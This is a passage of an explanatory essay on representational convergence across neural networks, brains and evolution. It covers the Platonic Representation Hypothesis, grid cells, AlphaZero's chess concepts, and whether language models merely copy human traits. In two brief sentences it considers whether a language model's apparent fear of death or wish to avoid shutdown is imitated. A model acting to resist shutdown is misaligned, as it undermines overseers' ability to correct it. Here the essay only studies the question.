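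Real pictures and sentences lose information, and the proof does not cover such cases. Huh and colleagues themselves give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys.

### What survived the corrections

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that width and depth can each make larger networks look more alike than they are. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, and when there are few items to compare, measures such as CKA then give unrelated networks a score well above zero. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 chance results will be higher than a typical one.

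Their remedy was to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and then repeat the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. Many shuffles show which score unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. If that threshold is 0.03 and the real score is 0.16, the corrected score is

(0.16 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03) = 0.13

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, the CKA score correlated at 0.86 with the language model's performance. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, and similarity no longer rose systematically with model size. For nearest-neighbor overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and they named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This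 claim is weaker than convergence on the overall geometry, because two networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbors.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The researchers therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two networks share. In the five-picture example, both networks link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to truck, so they match perfectly even though their nearest-neighbor overlap is only 0.6. Across the 204 real pairs, the new measure and nearest-neighbor overlap gave almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation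 of 0.968, so convergence is not limited to close neighbors.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. After putting the networks on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight of

e^(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)| / *τ*)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller *τ* is stricter. They weighted shared neighbors in the same way.

| *τ* | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbor score that remained in real networks |
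|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.001 | 6% |

The low score in the last row means little by itself, because at that setting even a 10% difference counts as almost no match. But the tendency of more capable models to be more alike, which is the main evidence for convergence, also weakened under a stricter standard. Networks seem to be converging much more on which things are related than on how far apart those things are.

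One possible reason is that networks learn the same attributes but give them different weights. A cat and a dog share fur, four legs and a place in the home, while a cat and a truck share almost nothing. Most ways of weighting these attributes put the cat nearer to the dog, but the exact distances depend on the weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proved a version of this for networks whose representations are approximately sums of a few attributes. It also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. Its results suggest that the noise in a word's representation falls with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise. More data should therefore remove some of the disagreement between networks.

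Even a perfect match between two networks would not show what they represent. If boats in photographs are nearly always on water, the networks could group the boats by their shape or by the water around them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on which patterns vary together cannot settle such questions.

### Brains and networks

Comparing networks with brains gives more direct evidence about whether different optimization processes lead to the same representations, because brains are shaped by both natural selection and learning within a lifetime. Researchers typically record brain activity while an animal or a person looks at pictures, then try to predict each response from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer of a network.

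*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reviews the main findings on how trained networks resemble the visual cortex. In the cortex's first visual area, many neurons each respond to edges at a particular angle. Networks trained only to name objects develop similar edge detectors in their early layers. The order of processing also tends to match, with early layers best predicting activity in early visual areas, middle layers in intermediate areas, and late layers in areas that respond to whole objects. Networks that are better at their task usually predict brain activity better.

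The edge detectors are good evidence that vision can arrive at this solution without natural selection, but the networks are not entirely independent of brains. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, successful vision networks used successive operations that resemble the hierarchy of cells David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described in the visual system. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, discuss evidence that this design helps explain the match with brains even before training. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

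The match is also only partial. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* broke down the activity of vision networks into dimensions, or separate patterns of variation. It examined 149,743 dimensions in 19 networks with different designs and 43,132 in nine networks with the same design but trained on different tasks. Most dimensions occurred in only one network and had no counterpart in the brain. A small subset occurred in many networks and also matched the brain unusually well. We would expect this if part of each representation came from the visual world and the rest from accidents of training.

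A network can also resemble the brain because of choices the researchers made, and this may have happened with grid cells. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the ground. These cells seem to help an animal track its position by adding up its own movements, which neuroscientists call path integration. When networks trained on path integration developed units with similar patterns, the task seemed to explain grid cells.

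Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in 2022. They tested many variations in the design and settings of such networks and concluded that the grid patterns might come more from incidental choices than from the task. One such choice is the signal that the network learns to predict. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, describes a setup in which each signal is high at one place and low in a ring around it. The ring has a fixed size, so the researchers may have supplied part of the regular spacing themselves. Grid cells in the brain form several groups with different spacings. One model reproduced such groups, but its designers had built the division into the network.

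The task still seems to explain something. The review reports that the pressure to encode position efficiently can be enough to make networks form hexagonal patterns, but that these patterns do not line up with one another. Adding path integration aligns them, as in real grid cells. However, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) also reports grid-like activity in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. A hexagonal pattern is therefore not enough to show that a network and a rat solved the same problem.

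### Hard tasks and few solutions

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for convergence: larger networks are better able to find the best solution, networks favor simple solutions, and a network trained on many tasks has fewer solutions to choose from. The third resembles the contravariance principle of the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions. If there are a million possible representations and each new task rules out 90% of those that remain, six tasks leave only one. But the number falls this quickly only if the tasks rule out different representations. Six tasks that all depend on recognizing fur would leave many of them.

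Yamins and Nayebi turned this principle into theorems. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear formula translates one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match. Suppose a light is *x* steps to the right of center and *y* steps above it. Network A has one neuron for *x* and one for *y*, while network B has one for *x* + *y* and one for *x* − *y*. B's activity is easy to translate into A's, because half the sum of B's two numbers is *x* and half their difference is *y*. But most networks then apply a nonlinear step, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

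| Position of the light | A before | B before | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One step down | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

After this step, network A has the same activity for both positions but network B does not, so no formula can translate A's activity into B's. If a linear translation works both before and after such a step, the neurons involved must match one to one.

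A "hard" task, in this theory, is one that forces a layer to use many of its neurons in this nonlinear way. If *m* is the smallest number of neurons that any network of that design must use to perform well, and the layer has *d* neurons, then

share of neurons that match ≥ *m*/*d*

If a layer has 100 neurons and a task needs at least 80 of them, two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinear step must share at least 80% of their neurons. An easy task might need only five, and the theorem would then guarantee very little overlap.

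A second theorem explains why two networks should be weakly aligned. It requires the networks to be "minimal", meaning that every neuron in a layer makes a distinct contribution. If two minimal networks match in their last layer, their earlier layers match too, except for a set of weights that random choice would almost never hit. Nayebi's earlier result showed that minimal agents with the same tests draw the same distinctions, but not that they arrange those distinctions similarly. The new theorem provides a linear translation between the networks, which is much closer to what researchers measure in brains.

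Real networks match only approximately, and small errors can grow on the way back. Suppose that the error in the last layer is *e* and that each step back multiplies it by at most *L*. After *s* steps, the share of the *d* neurons that match with an accuracy of at least *θ* is no lower than

1 − *e*²*L*^(2*s*) / ((1 − *θ*)²*d*)

If *e* is 0.1, *L* is 2, *θ* is 0.9 and *d* is 1,000, then at least 99.6% of neurons match one layer back. Five layers back, the formula gives a number below zero, so it doesn't guarantee that any neurons match. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated *L* for real networks, or measured how hard real tasks are or how close networks and brains come to being minimal. They say convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but we can't infer from this how much convergence to expect in an actual brain,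 which may contain many redundant neurons.

Some experiments support the principle. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Ann Huang and colleagues, in which harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks with memory unfold more similarly, even though their weights became more different. The two Picbreeder skulls may not be a counterexample, although the bred network and the SGD network drew the same picture with very different internal organization. Both networks used other kinds of neuron, and the SGD network, with its fractured representation, was probably not minimal.

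### How SGD chooses among equal solutions

Factors other than the task can also make networks converge. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. These networks can have infinitely many equally good solutions, most of which do not match one another.

For example, suppose a network has to reproduce two numbers. The first layer multiplies the first number by *u*, the second layer multiplies the result by *w*, and the second number passes through unchanged. The network succeeds whenever the product of *u* and *w* is 1. If both are 1, the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) are the same three points between the layers, and the nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is (1, 0). If *u* is 10 and *w* is 0.1, the second point becomes (10, 0), and the nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is now (0, 2).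 The two networks give identical outputs but differ in which inputs they represent as similar.

SGD does not treat these solutions equally. Real data contain noise, so even when the average error is as low as possible, each example still pushes the weights a little. The overall effect resembles an additional penalty:

loss + step size × average squared slope

In the example, if the two inputs and the noise in the targets vary equally, the part of this penalty that depends on *u* and *w* is proportional to *u*² + *w*². This is 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1, so SGD favors the first solution. Ziyin and Chuang proved that solutions that minimize this penalty have matching representations in every pair of layers, apart from rotation and overall scale. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive their data in different forms, as long as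 each form preserves all the information.

However, the match is fragile. With exact gradients and infinitely small steps, the penalty disappears and the result depends on the starting weights. Weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, also breaks the match. In a two-layer network that uses only weight decay, giving the first number in centimeters instead of meters makes it √100 = 10 times as prominent, relative to the second, in the middle of the network. The match also fails if each network's data contain relevant features missing from the other's.

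In these networks, more than one representation can solve the task, and the optimizer determines which one the network learns. Natural selection might favor the same solution as SGD in the example, although we might not expect such agreement in general if the optimizer were the main cause of convergence. If mutations change *u* and *w* by small random amounts, the average squared change in their product is also proportional to *u*² + *w*². The solution that SGD favors is therefore the one that mutations disturb least, and selection can favor such solutions when mutations are frequent, as it did in the contests between digital organisms. Whether the same holds for large nonlinear networks is unknown.

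### Data, objective and design

Most networks differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why they agree. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. They tested whether pairs of models that were similar on one set were also similar on the others. The average correlation between sets was 0.756, so similarity on one set is a fairly good guide to similarity on another.

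The training objective, the score that training improves, made the most difference. Models trained to match pictures with text had the most similar representations. Models that learned from pictures without labels, for example by filling in missing parts, had the most consistent pattern of similarities across image sets, and models trained to name labeled categories had the least consistent. Design and size mattered less. Ciernik and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only the models trained on pictures and text had used the largest datasets.

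They also found that models can perform well without having similar representations. On ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of many kinds of objects, many pairs of models did well even though their representations had little in common. They found no such pairs on sets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers. The researchers suggest that varied pictures offer more clues from context, so different strategies can succeed. A model can recognize a boat by its hull or by the sea, but two species of flower may differ in only a few details. Good performance therefore makes networks more alike only when the task leaves few shortcuts.

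Training data seem to matter more than the objective for how closely a network resembles the human brain. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, used 224 models to predict brain scans of people looking at pictures. Models with very different designs and objectives did about equally well when other factors were the same. The images used in training had the largest and most consistent effect. This is compatible with Ciernik's result, because two networks can predict the brain equally well and still differ from each other. Ciernik's models had also all learned from large, varied image collections, and the team found that less varied training data did affect consistency.

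Recordings from monkeys gave a similar result. *Taskonomy* networks share a design, a set of images and a training method, and differ only in their task. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* compared the *Taskonomy* networks that had learned to classify with networks trained on ImageNet. Whatever their design, the ImageNet networks better predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area. The richer data seem to have helped here too, although the training labels also differed.

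A network's design still limits how similar its representations become to those of other networks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained identical networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a table with a rope on it. Each network received its input from a different vision model, which stayed fixed. The networks' representations generally became more alike during training when their vision models were transformers. The network with an older convolutional model remained the least similar in every environment. Poor performance cannot fully explain this, because the convolutional version succeeded 76% of the time in the maze, about as often as several of the transformers, although it did much worse at pushing objects (26% against 90% for the best model).

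### From networks to minds

The number of comparisons in these studies makes the evidence look broader than it is. The 204 pairs of vision and language models come from 12 language models and 17 vision models, which belong to a few families. All of them were trained with some form of gradient descent. Their pictures and captions also came from people, who photograph what interests them, usually center it in the frame, and describe what other people would notice. A thousand more networks of this kind would make the measurements more precise but do little to show what a mind with other senses or another history would represent.

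Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks could also converge partly because the people who build them make similar choices. Researchers often try to make AI systems reason and perform like humans, and they tend to keep the designs that run well on available chips. Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform many tasks. Single-task systems, such as a program that predicts protein shapes and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have almost nothing in common.

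The case for a cognitive universal is strongest when very different systems share a feature. Edge detectors are the best example here, since they appear both in animals and in networks trained only to name objects, and edges are common in any scene with solid objects and light. The broader tendency to group the same things together is also plausibly universal among minds that face similar tasks in the same world, though most of the evidence comes from systems with much else in common. Exact distances and most individual dimensions vary too much, even among current networks, to be likely universals.

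A more informative test would be to train one network by gradient descent and another by an evolutionary method, both from random weights, on images that a robot collected without human selection. If both networks still represented the same things as similar, neither gradient descent nor human choices could explain the match. Adding a sense that humans lack, such as a bat's echolocation, would show how much the match depends on what a mind can perceive.

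Like the theorems about world models, such a test would concern abilities rather than motives. Two robots could represent snakes the same way even if one avoided them and the other searched for them.

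## Whether language models are independent evidence, given that they learn from human text

Because language models learn from human writing, any trait they share with people could be a copy. Biologists have a similar problem when they use species as evidence. The more than 1,000 species of bat all inherited their wings from one winged ancestor, so they count as a single case of wings evolving. The evidence that flying animals need wings comes from the four times wings evolved separately, and more species of bat would not strengthen it.

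If a trait arises by accident, with an even chance in each new lineage, the probability that ten separate lineages all acquire it is 1 in 1,024, so chance is a poor explanation when all ten have it. If ten species inherit the trait from one ancestor, the probability is 1 in 2, because only the ancestor had to acquire it. Ten language models that learned a trait from human writing are like those ten species, with human writers as the ancestor. The trait may still be useful to the models, but the fact that they share it with humans is not evidence that it is.

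Language models are also related to one another, because developers often finetune the same pretrained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested how much the pretrained model affects 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They finetuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions. Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared only their finetuning data. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in both design and training text, so either could explain this result.

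If every pair among *n* models has a correlation of *c*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, 41 models are worth about two independent ones, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth only about eight.

### Shared errors in reasoning

The argument "All whales swim, and some animals that swim are mammals, so some whales are mammals" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, because the swimming mammals might all be otters. People often accept such arguments, but they notice the flaw more easily if "lizards" replaces "mammals". Psychologists call this a content effect because what an argument is about affects how people judge its logic.

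Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and several language models newly written problems of this kind. Both were more accurate when the logic agreed with prior beliefs. The models also tended to be more confident on the problems that people answered quickly.

Another of their tasks is more relevant to evolution. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show a beer, a soda and the ages 25 and 16. Some psychologists attribute this to an evolved human mechanism for social reasoning. The models also did better with realistic rules, though for two of the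 five models the advantage was only marginally significant. A learner can therefore show this effect without having evolved such a mechanism, but if humans did evolve one, its effects would appear throughout the text the models learned from.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins. The models may have copied human mistakes, or people and models may both rely on belief because it usually helps. A small calculation shows how it could help. Suppose that 80% of the arguments someone meets with believable conclusions are valid, and that the person's own check of the logic is right 70% of the time. If the check finds a flaw in such an argument, the probability that the argument is valid anyway is

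(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The person should therefore accept it. If the check were right 95% of the time, the probability would be 17%, and the person should trust the check. On this account, any mind with imperfect logic in a world like ours should have content effects, and these effects should shrink as its logic improves.

Language models' bias toward judging arguments with believable conclusions valid shrinks when they reason step by step. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it recognized 100% of valid arguments with true conclusions but 61% of those with false ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 98% of the time when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true. The average gap was 35 percentage points, and it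 fell to about 10 when the model wrote out its reasoning. In another model it fell from 21 points to 1. Copying human text could also explain this, since people who write out their arguments are usually being careful.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a cause inside the models. The pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones is similar to the one that separates valid arguments from invalid ones, and adding either pattern to a model's activity could change its judgment of the other property. This explains how the models make the mistake but not why training made the patterns so similar.

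Some results do not fit the idea that models simply copy human text. On the card task, the models made the typical human error less often than people did. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most models, but they were better at formal logic than at judging plausibility, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Itzhak and colleagues found that, on one measure of belief bias, a finetuned T5 scored 0.50 in the human direction while a finetuned OLMo scored 0.32 in the opposite direction.

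### False beliefs

John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves the book to a basket. A reader has to keep track of John's outdated belief to predict that he will look in the box. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages like this one. In half of them, the character sees the object being moved. The researchers cut off each passage just before the location and compared the probabilities each model gave to the two possible words, here "box" and "basket".

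Fourteen of the models responded reliably to whether John knew about the move. The best were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, because whether John had seen the move still helped to predict them.

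People and models did match on another effect, as both were more likely to choose the original location when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with "John looks for the book in the". The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" often appears in text where the belief is doubtful or wrong, so a learner could pick up this bias from word patterns alone. Tracking who saw what may require a model of the situation, which is harder to learn from text.

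In this study, the models' failure to match people is more informative than their success. A human-like response could be copied from human text, but if a model has read far more than any person and still falls short, text may not be enough for a learner of that kind. This does not show that human social reasoning needs a special product of evolution, because people also learn from seeing and talking to others, and the sample left out the strongest closed models, which might match people. The 41 models also came from only five families, so they provide far fewer than 41 independent tests.

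### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess without training on human games. It started with the rules and random weights, played against itself, and used gradient descent to improve its choice of moves and its predictions of who would win.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. They recorded the network's activity on positions from human games, then tried to predict each concept from a weighted sum of the activity in one layer. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with evaluation rules written by people, and the researchers programmed 116 more. As controls, they tried to predict the same concepts from the raw board and to predict random numbers from the network's activity.

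The network encoded many human concepts. After 64,000 training steps, activity in its middle layers predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The network also encoded whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The values it gave each type of piece approached those that beginners learn, and it learned them before subtler ideas such as king safety. Other concepts were weak or absent, especially ones about pawns, although the method may be poor at detecting those. The method can also mistake something correlated with a concept for the concept itself.

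AlphaZero's first moves in chess became less varied as it trained, whereas human first moves became more varied over time. This variety can be measured as entropy. Choosing at random among White's 20 possible first moves gives an entropy of log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. AlphaZero started there and fell to about 3 bits. Recorded human play rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits by the end of the twentieth century.

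AlphaZero's training runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four runs came to choose one reply for Black about 90% of the time, and the other two preferred a different reply almost as strongly. Experts consider the two replies about equally good. AlphaZero agreed with people about the value of pieces, which strongly affects who wins, but its choice between equally good moves seems to have depended on chance.

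AlphaZero also had ideas that human players lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it passed two tests:

- **It could be taught.** An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves had to improve after training on examples of the pattern. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
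- **It was new.** The activity produced by AlphaZero's own games had to describe the pattern better than the activity produced by human games did. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. Each grandmaster had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and their combined total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no group that practiced without seeing the solutions, and the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the improvement may have other causes.

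In one puzzle, AlphaZero provoked a small weakness in Black's pawns that would later make it worth giving up its queen for two less valuable pieces. Many of the new concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early. Schut and colleagues suggest that these rules keep people from considering some good moves. The rules may also save human players a lot of calculation, in which case the difference between human play and AlphaZero's comes from how much a learner can calculate as well as from who taught it.

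### Human choices from arithmetic

People tend to avoid risk when choosing between possible gains, and to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. A language model with these tendencies could have learned them from human writing. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, trained a small language model on a million computer-generated equations and no ordinary text. A typical equation was 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is also how to calculate the expected value of a 50% chance of winning 100.

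The researchers then used the model's internal activity to predict people's choices between gambles. On the largest set of problems, this activity explained 70.8% of the variation, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, the leading psychological account of such choices. The activity also represented numbers in a human-like way. The model's fitted loss aversion was 1.4, where 1 means none and people typically score about 2.25.

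This is evidence against copying, but the study used human data in two places. First, the researchers fitted the final prediction to human choices, which gives a network with hundreds of adjustable numbers an advantage over a simple theory. An untrained network fitted in the same way explained only 21%, however, so flexibility is not the whole explanation. Second, the human-like curves were clearest when the sums used realistic frequencies of probabilities and amounts, which the researchers took from English phrases and British bank payments. The model never chose a gamble itself, so the study concerns how it represents numbers rather than whether it is averse to losses.

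### Text as a record of the world

One reply to the worry about copying is that human writing describes a world people did not invent. People write that dropped glasses break because they do, so a model that learns this from text has learned something true about glass. The partial match between text and image models suggests that text preserves some of the world's structure.

This reply works better for facts than for attitudes. Newspapers report most plane crashes and few car crashes because editors find plane crashes more interesting, so a model that judged danger by how often people write about it would overestimate the risk of flying. A model's apparent fear of death could similarly come from what people choose to write about, even if everything it had learned about death was accurate.

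Text can also teach models to do more than repeat familiar phrases. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving them examples to imitate. The languages' rules went against common patterns in real text, yet the models' answers generally moved in the direction the rules required, and some translations were exactly right. The models could not have copied those answers, though they may have learned to follow unfamiliar rules from the many explanations people have written.

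### Separating copying from convergence

Three kinds of experiment could show whether a model copied a trait or developed it because of the problem it had to solve.

| Experiment | If the trait is a copy | If it comes from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the same problem without human data | It disappears | It appears anyway |
| Remove human examples of the trait from the text | It weakens | It remains |
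| Keep the text, but make the trait harmful to performance | It persists at first | It fades with training |

AlphaZero is the best example of the first experiment. Linguists have tried the second on grammar. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) found that models can learn to handle phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from related constructions, even if researchers remove every example of such phrases from the training text. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) traced this indirect learning for 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, it identified the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples, and found that removing them lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences.

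A trait that survives such filtering could therefore still come from human writing. Deleting the word "afraid" from a model's training text would not remove fear, because the model would learn much the same thing from stories of people running away or locking their doors. Filtering can also have side effects. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that models sometimes got better at forming questions when trained without direct examples, perhaps because the deleted sentences were complicated.

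The third experiment is harder to interpret with existing models, because the training that follows pretraining usually includes more human examples and judgments. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that this later training reduces the models' resemblance to people. We would expect this if the models had copied some human traits that no longer helped them, but the later training could also have taught them a different style.

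Training on human text does not guarantee human goals either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) let models choose which goals to practice, and most chose differently from people. Telling them to act as human participants made little difference. A human-like motive in a language model, such as an apparent wish to avoid being shut down, could be imitation, but its presence in the training text is not enough to show that it is.

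## What is inherited, what is learned, and where pretraining fits

The human traits that language models may copy are partly inherited and partly learned. Natural selection shapes a brain's starting state over many generations, and experience then changes that brain within one life. Selection also affects learning, because an animal can inherit a tendency to learn some things more easily than others.

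Biologists can separate inherited from learned behavior by having mothers of one species raise the pups of another. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents, as Anthony Zador (2019) reports in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, so the difference must be inherited. Other abilities are partly inherited and partly learned. Rats have neurons called place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they leave the nest to explore, so the readiness to make maps is innate, but a map's contents depend on where the rat has been.

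Jane Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes learning as nested loops, in which each slower loop makes the faster one inside it more efficient. Evolution supplies very general expectations, such as a basic sense of how objects move. Over a lifetime, a person learns how to get around cities, and can then find a restaurant in a new city quickly.

An innate skill has the advantage where conditions stay the same, as for the cactus bee, but many animals need a mix of innate and learned skills. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are, because their locations differ for each animal.

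### Hinton and Nowlan's needle in a haystack

Learning can also change what later generations inherit, even though nothing an animal learns is written into its genes. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) gave the first demonstration on a computer.

Their organism has 20 possible connections in its brain and benefits only if all 20 are right. One gene controls each connection, and each gene can be correct, wrong or open, which means that it leaves the connection to learning. At the start, a gene has a 25% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being open. Each of 1,000 individuals then gets up to 1,000 trials. On every trial it sets its open connections at random, and it stops if all 20 are right. If it succeeds on trial *i*, its fitness is

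1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*) / 1,000

so success on trial 500 gives a fitness of 10.5. An individual with 20 correct genes needs no trials and has a fitness of 20. An individual with even one wrong gene can never succeed and has a fitness of 1. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents, and each child takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other.

Without open genes, there would be 2^20 possible combinations, or about a million, and 19 correct genes would be worth no more than none. Selection would have nothing to work with until somebody happened to have all 20. Learning changes this. If an individual has *q* open genes and no wrong ones, each trial succeeds with a probability of 1/2^*q*, so fewer open genes mean earlier success. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated the expected fitness:

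| Open genes (none wrong) | Chance of success per trial | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 19.8 |
| 0 | no trials needed | 20 |

About three of the first 1,000 individuals have no wrong genes, since 0.75^20 is 0.3%. They typically have about 13 open genes and an expected fitness of about 2, twice that of nearly everyone else. Their children inherit only the genes and have to learn the rest again, but each open gene that a descendant replaces with a correct one raises its expected fitness, so selection can now improve the genes gradually. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack when someone tells you that you are getting close.

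Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that in the published run, the wrong genes had disappeared by about the 20th generation, leaving roughly 55% of the genes correct and 45% open. *How to Shift Bias* puts the average fitness after 50 generations at about 11.6, compared with about 1 if nobody could learn.

Hinton and Nowlan explained the remaining open genes by arguing that selection is weak when fitness is already near its maximum. An individual with three open genes needs only eight trials on average, so inheriting those three connections would raise its fitness by less than 1%. This explains three open genes well, but not nine of the 20 (45%). Going from nine open genes to eight raises expected fitness from 11.6 to 15.2, so selection should favor the change.

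Harvey reran the simulation 20 times and found only 6% to 20% of genes still open after 500 generations. He could not account for the original 45% and pointed out that the original graph had been drawn by hand. Harvey attributes the remaining open genes mainly to chance. The first very successful individual has so many descendants that within about ten generations it is typically the source of at least half the population's genes, including any it happened to have open. After that, the share of individuals with a given gene open drifts at random until it reaches all or none. In 19 of the 20 runs, at least one gene ended up open in every individual. Part of an ability can therefore remain learned because one ancestor happened to have a gene open, even when inheriting that part would be slightly better.

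### What later critics corrected

Hinton and Nowlan also believed that evolution without learning could not keep the solution even if it found it, because mating would break up the set of 20 correct genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed this is wrong. A perfect individual is 20 times as fit as the others, so suppose it has 20 children. Each child takes its genes from the perfect parent up to a random cut, and the rest from a partner whose genes are correct half the time. The child is perfect with probability 1/2 if one gene comes from the partner, 1/4 if two do, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cuts, the probability is about 1/19. The perfect parent therefore has about 20/19 perfect children on average, which is just over one, so the number of perfect individuals grows on average. In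 simulations without learning, the correct genes took over in 14 of 100 runs.

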